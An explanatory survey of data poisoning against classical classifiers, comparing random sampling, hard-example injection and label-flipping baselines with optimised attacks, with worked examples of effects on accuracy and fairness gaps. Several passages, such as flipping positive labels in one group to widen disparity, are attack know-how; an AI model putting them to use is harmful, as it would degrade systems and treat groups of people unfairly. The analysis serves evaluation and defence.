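# Simple Poisoning Baselines and Optimised Attacks on Learned Classifiers

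## Poisoning, budgets and the two kinds of damage

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts part of a machine-learning model's training set so that training produces a worse model. Spam filters are an old example. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker who fills spam messages with words from ordinary mail can make a filter treat ordinary mail as spam. Any system that retrains on data from the web or from its users is open to similar attacks.

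In a simple poisoning attack, the attacker might add examples picked at random or give random examples the wrong label. In an optimised attack, the attacker searches for the poison that maximises an explicit measure of damage. Researchers who propose an optimised attack usually report that it beats a few simple ones. How convincing that result is depends on what each attacker could change, how much poison each could use and how the researchers measured the damage.

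### The classifier and the attacker

A binary classifier takes the features of a case, written as a list of numbers, and labels the case positive or negative. It is trained on labelled examples. A loss function scores each prediction, with higher scores for worse ones, and training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the total loss. In logistic regression, a standard model in poisoning experiments, a case with features x has the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−β·x)) of being positive, where β is the list of coefficients set in training. The loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. For a positive example, the loss is about 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.3 if p is 0.1.

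Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, write out the condition that holds at the end of training, which shows why bad data does harm. Each example contributes (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability of a positive label, y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, and x is the example's feature vector. These contributions and a term that penalises large coefficients must sum to zero. An example that the model confidently gets right contributes almost nothing, while one whose label contradicts a confident prediction contributes nearly as much as it can. Poisoned examples count in the sum just as clean ones do, so the coefficients shift until the sum is zero again.

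*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) defines indiscriminate poisoning as an attack meant to raise the error on clean test data in general. In a backdoor attack, such as the one in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), the attacker wants a model that is accurate on clean inputs but wrong on inputs that carry a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In a targeted attack, as defined in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker wants to change the classification of one chosen test point. Finding the most damaging indiscriminate poison is a nested optimisation problem, because the attacker can judge each candidate only by the model that would result from training on it.

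### What the attacker may change

The least capable attacker can only choose which examples from a pool of real ones, the attack pool, enter the training set, without changing their features or labels. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) call this adversarial sampling in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*. They give the example of loan applications, where an attacker may be unable to invent applicants but still able to influence which applications enter the training data.

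An attacker who also influences decisions about those applications can change labels, which Chang and colleagues call adversarial labelling. This doubles the set of candidates, since each example in the pool can be used with either its original label or the opposite one.

The highest level adds control over the features. The attacker in Costa and colleagues may set each feature to any value within the range of the clean training data, including combinations that no real case shows, but has no choice of labels, because every second poisoned point is positive and the rest are negative. This attacker has far more freedom over features than one limited to adversarial labelling, but less over labels, so the three levels are only a rough ordering. Where a higher level does include everything a lower one permits, a stronger result at the higher level may come from the extra power alone.

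### Counting the poison

The budget, ε, is the number of poisoned points divided by n, the number of points in the clean set. Chang and colleagues use an average of 2,111 clean points in their experiments on COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records used to train models to predict reoffending. At ε = 0.1 their attacker adds 211 points, which make up 9.1 per cent of the resulting training set of 2,322. In general, poisoned points make up ε/(1 + ε) of the training set, or 16.7 per cent at ε = 0.2.

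An attacker who instead replaces 211 of the 2,111 points leaves the set the same size, so the poison makes up a full 10 per cent of it. Replacement also removes 211 clean examples, leaving only 1,900 to counteract the poison. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers this kind of replacement, with or without new labels. Flipping labels in place, which is all the attacker in Gupta and colleagues can do, has the same effect on the count.

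Wording in the literature can obscure the difference. Chang and colleagues define ε as the ratio of poisoned to clean points, but in one passage they describe ε = 0.1 as control of 10 per cent of the training data, which would require adding about 235 points. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* the poisoned fraction refers to one class only, and 10 per cent of one class is 5 per cent of a set with two equal classes. These discrepancies are small at small budgets and grow with ε.

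### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is test accuracy, the share of clean test points that the trained model labels correctly. It is coarser than the loss. If the predicted probability for a positive example falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the loss rises, but accuracy doesn't change because the prediction is still positive. On Spambase, a collection of emails for spam filtering, the loss on the clean training data under the attack by Costa and colleagues rose from about 908 at ε = 0.05 to 998 at ε = 0.2, while the drop in test accuracy stayed between 0.26 and 0.27.

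Poisoning can also hurt one group of people more than another, which overall accuracy may not show. Chan and Tong (2025) design the attack in *Adversarial Bias* to widen the disparity between groups while keeping accuracy high enough that anyone who doesn't monitor the groups won't notice.

Two measures of disparity recur, and both divide the test points into two groups by a protected attribute such as race or sex. The equalised-odds gap compares error rates between the groups, once among points whose true label is positive and once among points whose true label is negative, and takes the larger difference. With S for the group, Y for the true label and f(X) for the prediction, it is

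max over y ∈ {0, 1} of |Pr(f(X) ≠ y given S = 0, Y = y) − Pr(f(X) ≠ y given S = 1, Y = y)|.

Chan and Tong compare rates of positive predictions, while Chang and colleagues compare errors, and the result is the same number. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share of positive predictions, and it ignores the true label. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to a software library for assessing fairness, lists statistical parity among the other names for demographic parity.

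Take 300 invented test points, 200 in group A and 100 in group B, and a classifier with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Points with a positive label | 100 | 20 |
| Errors among them | 10 (10%) | 8 (40%) |
| Points with a negative label | 100 | 80 |
| Errors among them | 10 (10%) | 4 (5%) |
| Positive predictions | 100 of 200 (50%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The classifier gets 268 of 300 points right, an accuracy of 89.3 per cent. Error rates differ between the groups by 0.30 among the positives and by 0.05 among the negatives, so the equalised-odds gap, the larger of the two, is 0.30. The demographic parity gap is 0.34. The figure of 0.30 rests on only 20 positive points in group B, where one more mistake would add 0.05 to it. Real benchmarks have the same weakness. In the clean COMPAS set of Chang and colleagues, the smallest combination of group and label holds 7.2 per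 cent of the points, which would be about 38 of their 528 test points if the proportion is the same there.

Three other classifiers on the same 300 points show how the measures behave at the extremes:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Equalised-odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 89.3% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always correct | 100% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Always negative | 60% | 0 | 0 |
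| Positive for A, negative for B | 60% | 1 | 1 |

A perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap here because positive labels are more common in group A. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, treat this as a flaw in demographic parity and propose equalised odds partly for that reason. They also point out that a constant classifier satisfies equalised odds trivially. It gets every positive point wrong and every negative point right in both groups. An attack that ruins a model can therefore reduce its gap to zero, which would look like an improvement to a reader who checked only the gap. The last row shows the opposite extreme, which Chan and Tong call maximally unfair. The prediction is just the point's group, so both gaps are 1. In this example, its accuracy equals that of the constant classifier.

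The constant classifier is useful in another way. If it always predicts the more common label, its accuracy marks the level at which a trained model has become useless. After Chang and colleagues set aside the hardest examples, a clean logistic regression reached 94 per cent on COMPAS and a constant classifier would reach about 61, which leaves an attacker some 33 points to take away. On Adult, census records from which a model predicts incomes above $50,000, the clean model also reached 94 per cent but the constant classifier reached 81. A loss of 10 points uses up less than a third of the available room on COMPAS and about three quarters of it on Adult. (The level is no floor, since a model can be wrong more often than a constant one.)

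Costa and colleagues supplement accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a constant classifier. On College, where 73 per cent of labels are positive, their attack at ε = 0.15 lowered accuracy by a seemingly moderate 0.185 but reduced the correlation to nearly zero. On Smarket, where the task is to predict whether the stock market rises, accuracy dropped by at most 0.012 on average. The clean model had little predictive skill to lose, since its accuracy was 0.512 and 52 per cent of labels were positive.

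### Models trained under a fairness constraint

An unconstrained model only minimises the loss, while a fairness-constrained model must also keep a measure of disparity no higher than a set level δ, where δ = 0 requires exact equality. Two ways of producing a fairness-constrained model are relevant here.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) builds the fairness constraint into training by solving a series of ordinary weighted classification problems. Each round trains a classifier with a separate weight on each example's error. The algorithm then raises the penalty wherever a group's rates differ too much from the overall rate, which changes the weights for the next round. The final model is a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. The constraint needs some slack because rates estimated from a finite sample carry error.

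Post-processing, the method of Hardt and colleagues, randomly changes some of the finished classifier's predictions and leaves training unchanged. It uses four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original prediction, and a small linear program finds the four that equalise the error rates at the lowest expected loss. In the worked example, the solution with the fewest expected errors turns about a third of group A's positive predictions negative and about 2 per cent of group B's negative predictions positive. Both groups then have error rates of 39 per cent among positives and 7 per cent among negatives. This reduces the equalised-odds gap to zero but lowers overall accuracy from 89.3 to 80.2 per cent. Nearly all of the loss is in group A, whose accuracy falls from 90 to 77 per cent, while group B's falls from 88 to just under 87.

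In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, both methods enforce the constraint on the whole training set, including the poisoned points. A model can satisfy the constraint there and still show a large gap on clean test data, so the test gap is the relevant measure of an attack. Both methods also make randomised predictions, and Chang and colleagues report their expected accuracy.

### What a baseline is for

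Suppose an attacker adds 211 points to the COMPAS set and accuracy falls from 94 to 88 per cent. Any 211 mislabelled points might have done as much, so the drop alone does not show whether the choice of points mattered. To test this, the attack can be compared with a baseline, which is a simple attack with little or no optimisation and the same budget. If 211 points with randomly flipped labels lower accuracy by five percentage points, careful selection accounts for only one of the six, whereas it accounts for all six if the random flips have no effect. Chang and colleagues use three baselines: random points from the attack pool, random points with their labels flipped, and random draws from the hard examples, which are real points on which a reference model has high loss. The budgets must be equal for the comparison to be fair, though other conditions also apply.

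Costa and colleagues compare their poisoned models only with the clean one. On Spambase, adding about 69 points cut accuracy by 0.26, a large drop for a 5 per cent budget. It is unclear how much of that drop a cruder attack with 69 points would have caused. Their search starts from poison with randomly drawn features, so they could have trained a model on one of those starting sets as a baseline with almost no extra work.

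## Adding real examples unchanged: random sampling and hard examples

Random sampling and hard examples are the mildest baselines, since both add real points to the clean set without changing their features or labels. The damage from either depends largely on how the added points differ from the clean data. A paper's description of its baselines does not always make this difference clear.

### Random sampling and the attack pool

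Let P be the distribution behind the clean set and Q the distribution of the attack pool. An attacker who adds εn points from Q to n points from P produces training data with the distribution

(P + εQ)/(1 + ε).

At ε = 0.1, the mixture is ten parts P to one part Q. Training on it amounts to minimising the average loss on P plus ε times the average loss on Q. The coefficients that minimise the loss on P therefore stay the same unless a small change to them would lower the loss on Q.

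If Q equals P, no such change exists, and the attacker has only given the victim 10 per cent more data. Random sampling then controls for the size of the training set and should have almost no effect, though it might help slightly. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) takes as its point of comparison the classical rate, under which test error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. At that rate, 10 per cent more data would reduce an error of 6 per cent to about 5.7 per cent.

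If Q differs from P, random sampling measures the effect of a distribution shift. Chang and colleagues removed the hardest 40 per cent of the COMPAS points before forming the clean and test sets, then put the removed points into the pool, where they make up 2,112 of 2,639 points (80 per cent). Van, Du and colleagues (2021) reuse this set-up in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*. The pool is therefore not a sample from the same distribution as the clean set, although both papers describe it as one.

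If H is the distribution of those hard points, then Q = 0.2P + 0.8H, and P + 0.1Q = 1.02P + 0.08H. Random sampling at a budget of 0.1 is therefore almost the same attack as adding only hard examples at a budget of 0.078. On Adult, Chang and colleagues removed only the hardest 10 per cent, and hard examples make up about 18 per cent of the pool, so the equivalent budget is 0.017. Comparing the random-sampling results on the two datasets therefore means comparing rather different attacks.

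A researcher can check for a shift by training a second classifier to tell pool points from clean ones. If the two distributions match, its output should be close to 0.5. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used a score of this kind on intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals, with models that predict whether a patient will die. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture from all the others left it at 0.842.

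So genuine records can make a model worse, but the loss was only 0.016 with three extra hospitals, a budget of roughly ε = 3. This kind of shift would probably do very little at ε = 0.1. The similarity score also predicts the change in AUC only weakly, with a correlation of −0.30 across pairs of hospitals.

### How researchers find hard examples

To build a hard set, an attacker trains a reference model on all the available data, computes its loss on every point and keeps a share of the points with the highest loss. The attacker can inject the hardest points or draw at random from the hard set. Chang et al. and Van et al. both draw at random, and both use a support vector machine (SVM) as the reference model. An SVM is a classifier that looks for a boundary with as much room as possible on either side. Both groups rank the points once, whereas many optimised attacks score the candidates again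 after each addition.

The cut-off determines how much of the hard set consists of errors. Under the hinge loss, the usual loss for an SVM, every point the model gets wrong has a higher loss than every point it gets right. Logistic regression reaches 67 per cent accuracy on the unfiltered COMPAS data. If the SVM did about as well, roughly five sixths of the hard set are points it got wrong, and the rest are points it got right by a small margin. On the unfiltered Adult data, logistic regression reaches 85 per cent accuracy and the cut-off is 10 per cent, so every hard example is probably an error.

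The filtering also removes the hardest points from the test set. If the injected examples teach the model something true about difficult cases, the test results will include any loss of accuracy on easy cases but not the gain on difficult ones. This biases the experiment towards finding harm.

In Van and colleagues' experiment at ε = 0.1, random sampling reduced the accuracy of a fairness-constrained SVM on COMPAS by 1.4 points, and hard examples reduced it by 3.5. That difference is larger than would be expected from budgets of 0.078 and 0.1, though each figure is an average of only five runs.

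### Mislabelled, ambiguous and rare points

A high loss means only that the label disagrees with the reference model's prediction. This can happen for several reasons, and the effect of an injected point would depend on the reason.

Some hard points are mislabelled, so an attacker who adds hard points unchanged may still be adding wrong labels. This has the same effect as flipping labels, except that the error was already in the data. *LiLAW* (2025), which presents a method for weighting training examples by difficulty, shows samples from a version of the image collection CIFAR-100 with noisy labels, and all the samples shown as hard have wrong labels.

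Other points are ambiguous because cases with the same features can have different outcomes. For example, a person with a short criminal record may reoffend, and the label is then correct even if it seemed unlikely. Suppose 60 per cent of the cases with a given set of features are positive, and the model predicts positive with probability 0.6. Adding a representative sample of these cases would not change the prediction. But the negatives have a loss of 0.92 and the positives 0.51, so ranking by loss selects the negatives first. Adding enough of them would turn the prediction negative and cut accuracy on these cases from 60 to 40 per cent, even though every label is correct. The low accuracy on unfiltered COMPAS suggests that many of its hard examples are of this kind.

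Finally, a correctly labelled point may be hard because the training set contains few others like it. Injecting more such points should improve the model's accuracy on that underrepresented group, though it can reduce accuracy on other groups if fitting the new points requires changing coefficients that all groups share.

These kinds of points are hard to tell apart. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) sorts regions of the data by how many examples they hold and how well the labels agree. If a region has many examples and nearly all share one label, an example with a different label is probably an error. If it has many examples but the labels are evenly split, nobody can identify the errors from the data alone. If it has few examples and the labels may be mixed, a rare but informative point looks much like a mislabelled one.

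Tracking a model's predictions during training helps somewhat to distinguish mislabelled images from hard but correctly labelled ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that predictions for mislabelled images mostly contradict the given label throughout training, while those for hard images are mixed. Prediction uncertainty does not reliably separate the two. If a paper says only that "hard examples" were injected, readers therefore cannot tell whether the experiment tested label noise, ambiguous cases or extra data on a rare group.

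### How strongly a hard example pulls

With logistic loss, we can calculate how much a hard point matters in training. The margin m is β·x for a positive example and −β·x for a negative one. A correct prediction has a positive margin, and a confident one has a margin far from zero. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and a point's weight in the gradient, which is the size of p − y in the training condition above, is 1/(1 + e^m).

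| Prediction | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| On the boundary | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Confident and wrong | −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| Very confident and wrong | −6 | 6.00 | 1.00 |

A point with margin −3 gets about 20 times the weight of one with margin +3. But the weight cannot exceed 1, so a point with margin −6 gets barely more weight than one with margin −3, despite having twice the loss. The attacker therefore gains less from injecting the top-ranked points than their losses suggest, unless those points also have large feature values.

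The rest of the training set can cancel most of this pull. Take an extreme case in which all 2,111 clean points have the same features and the same label, and 211 hard points have those features with the opposite label. When the clean points have a margin of 3, the hard points have a total weight of 201 against 100 for the clean ones, so training shrinks the coefficients. As the margin falls, the weight of the clean points rises quickly. Ignoring any penalty on large coefficients, the two sides balance when

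2,111/(1 + e^m) = 211/(1 + e^(−m)),

which gives e^m ≈ 10 and m ≈ 2.3. The predicted probability of the clean label is then 0.91, down from 0.95 at a margin of 3. The loss on the clean points has nearly doubled, but every one of them is still on the right side of the boundary and accuracy has not changed.

Hard points can also cancel one another's effects. If 211 points pull the classifier with equal strength in random directions, their combined pull is typically about √211, or 14.5, times that of a single point. That is 7 per cent of what it would be if they all pulled in the same direction. To do real damage, the added points must pull in a shared direction, and few clean points must pull the opposite way.

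Chang and colleagues report something similar even for points that their optimised attack selected. Unconstrained models got almost all of that poison wrong, and the researchers infer that the models ignored it. This inference is a little too strong, since a point that the model still gets wrong keeps a weight above 0.5. A better explanation is that the clean points outweighed the poison.

A flexible model can also bend its boundary around a hard point without changing its predictions elsewhere. Once the point has a large positive margin, it has almost no further influence on the model. A linear model is much less able to do this. Dohmatob notes a known result that a linear classifier with N features can memorise about 2N random points. Van and colleagues use 11 features for COMPAS, which would allow about 22 points, far fewer than the 211 that the attacker adds.

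Unsuitable data can also harm larger models. In *Striving for data-model efficiency*, Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022) trained small language models of several sizes to detect toxic comments aimed at particular groups. Adding comments about other groups sometimes lowered performance on the group in question, and more layers sometimes made the effect worse.

### When hard examples improve a model

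Developers often favour hard examples on purpose. In hard-example mining, they find the cases a model handles badly and train on them more often. Some data-pruning methods discard the easier part of the training set and keep only the hard part. If these practices work, an attack that injects hard examples could improve the model it targets.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) concluded from a theoretical model that a developer with abundant data should keep the hard examples and one with scarce data should keep the easy ones. Dohmatob proves a sharper version for a linear classifier. When examples greatly outnumber features, the best strategy keeps only about twice as many examples as there are features, all from a thin band close to the boundary. The error is then inversely proportional to the number of examples available instead of to its square root. With 40 features and 4,000 examples,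 his formulas give an error of about 2.4 per cent for training on everything and 0.23 per cent for training on the best 80. When features greatly outnumber examples, the best strategy keeps the easiest 54 per cent.

The proof assumes correct labels, bell-shaped features, a squared loss and a ranking that already uses the true boundary. No attacker or developer has all of these. Still, the proof implies that hard examples should be useful for COMPAS, which has 2,111 clean points and 11 features.

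"Hard" can mean close to the decision boundary or high in loss, and these definitions select different examples. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) gives the usual pruning rule, which keeps an example if its distance from the boundary is below a threshold, whatever its label. This rule treats points with margins of +3 and −3 as equally easy, whereas a ranking by loss puts the point at −3 among the hardest. The pruning results therefore support adding correctly labelled points close to the boundary, but they provide little evidence about the confident errors that make up most of the hard set in a poisoning experiment.

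This makes the baseline unreliable as an attack. Depending on the mixture, it might inject useful boundary cases, which could raise accuracy, or naturally mislabelled points, which could lower it. High loss is an unreliable sign of harm in other settings too. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) studied attacks that alter images to make a neural network misclassify a chosen target. Dropping the training examples with the highest loss removed mostly clean images and failed to eliminate the poisoned ones that made the attack work. A baseline that injects high-loss points may therefore be easy to beat, so beating it isn't enough to show that a new attack is strong.

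### Changing disparity with true labels

Both baselines can alter the disparity between groups even if every added label is true. The budget is an average over the whole training set, so a small group may receive far more than its share. In the COMPAS data of Chang and colleagues, positive cases from the smaller racial group are more than three times as common in the pool as in the clean set. Since the easy part of the pool has the same make-up as the clean set, we can work out the make-up of the hard part. The last two columns show the number of added points divided by the number of clean points in each row, at an overall budget of 0.1.

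| Group and label | Clean set | Pool | Hard examples | Budget, random sampling | Budget, hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, negative | 28.5% | 29.0% | 29.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Larger group, positive | 31.8% | 31.1% | 30.9% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Smaller group, negative | 32.5% | 16.0% | 11.9% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Smaller group, positive | 7.2% | 23.9% | 28.1% | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Random sampling raises the share of positives within the smaller group from 18 to 22 per cent, and hard examples raise it to 23. A model that uses group membership as a feature will tend to predict positive more often for that group. It should then misclassify fewer of the group's actual positives and more of its actual negatives. The equalised-odds gap may widen or narrow, depending on whether the groups' error rates initially differed more on positives or on negatives.

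Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) suggest in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* that such a mismatch is a main reason why extra data helps some groups and hurts others. They found that when an added source increased the mismatch for a minority group, accuracy for that group tended to fall. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because the mismatch sets a lower limit on the error rate. If a model predicts positive for 22 per cent of a group in which 18 per cent are positive, at least 4 per cent of its predictions for that group must be wrong.

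Their experiment started with 1,000 patients from one hospital and added 1,000 from another. Averaged over the hospitals, the best addition raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, the median one raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Adding as many patients as there were originally is a budget of 1, so a poisoning attack at 0.1 should have a much smaller effect. Tan and colleagues also ran the control in which Q equals P. In a second collection of records, adding 1,000 more emergency patients raised overall accuracy among emergency patients by 0.1 points but lowered it by 1.0 among Black patients. The test set of 400 had about 40 Black patients, so one point is less than half a patient and the drop could easily be due to chance.

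Rolf and colleagues give two possible causes of harm besides a mismatch in the share of positives, both with randomly sampled, unaltered data. If two groups need different intercepts but the model has only one, each extra point from group B moves the shared intercept away from the value that suits group A. If the same model suits both groups but group B's outcomes are noisier, a modest number of points from B hurts performance on A by adding noise, and the harm fades once B supplies enough data. The effects they measured on real book reviews were small and tended to appear only when the training set already held plenty of data on the group under test.

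Adding training data from the same source as the test data can still reduce accuracy. *When More is Less* (2023) added data from a second hospital to the training set, then tested the models on patients from that hospital. Accuracy for the worst-off group fell in 43 per cent of cases.

Overall performance may not reveal such a change. At the hospital where Shen and colleagues raised the AUC to 0.855 by adding data from similar hospitals, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups grew from 0.198 to 0.448, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 0.75 to 0.50. They attribute this to small samples, and the patient counts support that explanation. Tan and colleagues count only 42 Black patients among 2,529 at that hospital, so a test set of 400 would include six or seven. In a group that small, two patients can change accuracy by 25 points or more.

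## Flipping labels at random

In random label flipping, the attacker gives wrong labels to points chosen at random, without training a model or looking at the features. If the attacker flips both classes at the same rate, a flexible learner with enough data loses very little accuracy. Flips concentrated on one class or group can do much more damage.

### Ways of flipping labels

An attacker who can edit the clean set flips labels in place, so a budget of ε makes a share ε of the labels wrong. If the attacker can only add mislabelled points, the same budget makes a share ε/(1 + ε) of the labels wrong. To make half of all labels wrong, this attacker must add as many points as the clean set contains.

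These rates assume the labels were right before the attacker flipped them. The COMPAS pool of Chang and colleagues consists mostly of hard examples, and the reference model probably misclassified about two thirds of it. Flipping the label of a misclassified point gives it the label the model predicts. Only about a third of the flipped points would contradict the model, so random flipping at a budget of 0.1 might have little more effect than ordinary flipping at 0.03. On Adult, whose pool has far fewer hard examples, roughly four fifths of the flipped points would contradict the model.

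Flips are uniform if every point has the same chance of a wrong label. They are class-dependent or group-dependent if that chance differs between classes or groups. With more than two classes, the attacker must also choose which wrong label to assign.

### Why uniform flips change little

Let η be the probability that a case with given features is truly positive, and let ρ be the flip rate. A training label is positive if the case is positive and the attacker left it alone, or if the case is negative and the attacker flipped it. The probability of a positive training label is therefore

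(1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η) = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ.

Subtracting 1/2 from the label's probability after flipping gives (1 − 2ρ)(η − 1/2), which has the same sign as η − 1/2 whenever ρ is below 1/2. The best classifier predicts the more probable label at each point, so flipping doesn't change its predictions. At ρ = 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.74 and 0.56, which are both still above 1/2.

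In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) show that the flip rate may even vary from point to point, as long as it is below 1/2 and the same for both classes at each point. They also show that if a classifier's error on labels flipped uniformly at rate ρ is within one percentage point of the best possible, its error on true labels is within 1/(1 − 2ρ) points of the best possible, which is 1.67 points at ρ = 0.2.

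More classes make uniform flips weaker still. If there are c classes and the attacker picks the wrong label evenly from the other c − 1, the true class remains the most common label until ρ reaches (c − 1)/c, which is 0.9 for ten classes. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the general condition that the best classifier is unchanged exactly when the flips leave the most probable class the same at every point. An attacker who flips labels from one class to a single other class needs to flip only half of that class's labels to break this condition.

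*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) shows that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on which wrong labels are used. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels evenly across the other topics lowered a text classifier's accuracy by 3.4 points. Flipping the same share to the topic it most often confused with the right one, such as from login questions to password questions, lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies lost 6.9 and 10.1 points. When 40 per cent of the labels were flipped, the simpler classifier lost 19.5 points with even flips and 35.1 with confusable ones. The figures for the first classifier come from one run each.

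### Flipping one class more than the other

Now let ρ₁ be the flip rate for positives and ρ₀ the rate for negatives. The probability of a positive training label becomes (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)η + ρ₀. This equals 1/2 when

η = (1/2 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁),

a threshold given by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. If the attacker flips 20 per cent of the positives and no negatives, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The best classifier for the poisoned data then predicts negative for every case with η between 0.5 and 0.625.

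| Share of positives flipped in place | Threshold on η |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.556 |
| 20% | 0.625 |
| 30% | 0.714 |
| 40% | 0.833 |
| 50% | 1.000 |

Adding mislabelled copies is weaker than flipping labels in place here too. If the attacker adds mislabelled copies of 20 per cent of the positives, the threshold rises only to 0.556, the same as if the attacker had flipped 10 per cent in place.

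The loss of accuracy depends on how many cases lie between the old and new thresholds. Switching the prediction for a case lowers its expected accuracy from η to 1 − η, which is a drop of 24 points at η = 0.62 but only 2 at η = 0.51. If 10 per cent of all cases lie in the affected range and their average η is 0.56, overall accuracy falls by 1.2 points. Accuracy would barely fall on a dataset where the clean model is nearly always confident.

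Class-dependent flips also leave the ranking of cases unchanged as long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1, because the probability of a positive training label still rises with η. According to *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015), a learner can therefore optimise the AUC without knowing the flip rates. Measuring damage by AUC alone could miss most of this attack's effect on accuracy.

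A defender who knows the flip rates can undo the shift. When 20 per cent of positives are flipped, Natarajan and colleagues weight errors on points labelled positive by 0.6 and errors on points labelled negative by 0.4, which moves the threshold back to 0.5. In practice, they tune the weight by cross-validation. But *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that if the rates are unknown, flipped labels alone do not determine the best rule for clean data in most problems, so the defender would need some trusted labels or a further assumption.

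### Flipping labels in one group

The same shift can create a disparity between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same mix of cases: 40 per cent with η = 0.9, 20 per cent with η = 0.6 and 40 per cent with η = 0.1. The best classifier predicts positive for the first two kinds and treats both groups alike. An attacker then flips 20 per cent of the positive labels in group B, which is 5.2 per cent of all labels. In B's training data, the three probabilities become 0.72, 0.48 and 0.08. A classifier that uses group membership as a feature will predict negative for B's cases with η = 0.6.

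| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 80% |
| Errors among true positives | 7.7% | 30.8% |
| Errors among true negatives | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| Positive predictions | 60% | 40% |

The equalised-odds gap rises from 0 to 0.23 and the demographic parity gap from 0 to 0.20, while overall accuracy drops only from 84 to 82 per cent. Logistic regression can make this shift by changing one coefficient, because lowering the intercept for group B by 0.51 moves that group's threshold from 0.5 to 0.625.

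If the attacker instead flipped 20 per cent of all labels in group B, nearly twice as many labels would be wrong, but the probabilities would be 0.74, 0.56 and 0.26, and no prediction would change. The attack on positives would also fail in this example if the model had no information about group membership. The flips would then amount to 10 per cent of positives overall, which puts the threshold at 0.556, and the middle cases would stay positive. Whether random flips in one group produce disparity therefore depends on which labels the attacker flips and what information the model can use.

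### When uniform flips do harm

The derivation for uniform flips assumes that the learner knows the label probabilities at every point and can use any decision rule. Real learners have limited data and often a restricted set of rules.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analyse a learner that picks, from a finite list, the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. If each label is flipped with probability ρ, the correct rule disagrees with a share ρ of the labels on average, and a rule with a true error of α disagrees with ρ + α(1 − 2ρ). The gap between the two rules therefore shrinks as ρ grows. In their proof, the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ρ)². For 1,000 candidate rules, an error of at most 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, about 2,100 examples suffice when the flip rate is close to zero, compared with 5,900 at a rate of 0.2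 and 53,000 at 0.4.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the majority label among the k closest training points, shows the effect on a small scale. Take a region where every true label is positive and the attacker has flipped 20 per cent. With k = 25, the majority is wrong about 0.04 per cent of the time. With k = 5 it is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, and with k = 1 the full 20 per cent. The last case is also the simplest example of a model that memorises its training labels and repeats the errors in them. (Memorising need not be so costly in deep networks, which, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, can memorise poisoned points with little effect on the rest.)

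More data does not help some linear models overcome flipped labels. Cannings and colleagues tested linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and draws a straight boundary between them. In their simulation, one class was nine times as common as the other, and they flipped 30 per cent of the labels. As the amount of data grew, a nearest-neighbour classifier and an SVM came close to the lowest possible error of 7.0 per cent, but LDA did not.

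After the flips, about four in five points labelled as the rarer class really belonged to the common one, which distorts LDA's estimate of both classes. With unlimited data, their set-up implies that LDA would have an overall error of about 8.6 per cent but would miss 84 per cent of the rarer class, compared with 54 per cent for the best rule. Uniform flips can thus hurt a rare class without targeting it, although LDA is robust to them when the two classes are equally common.

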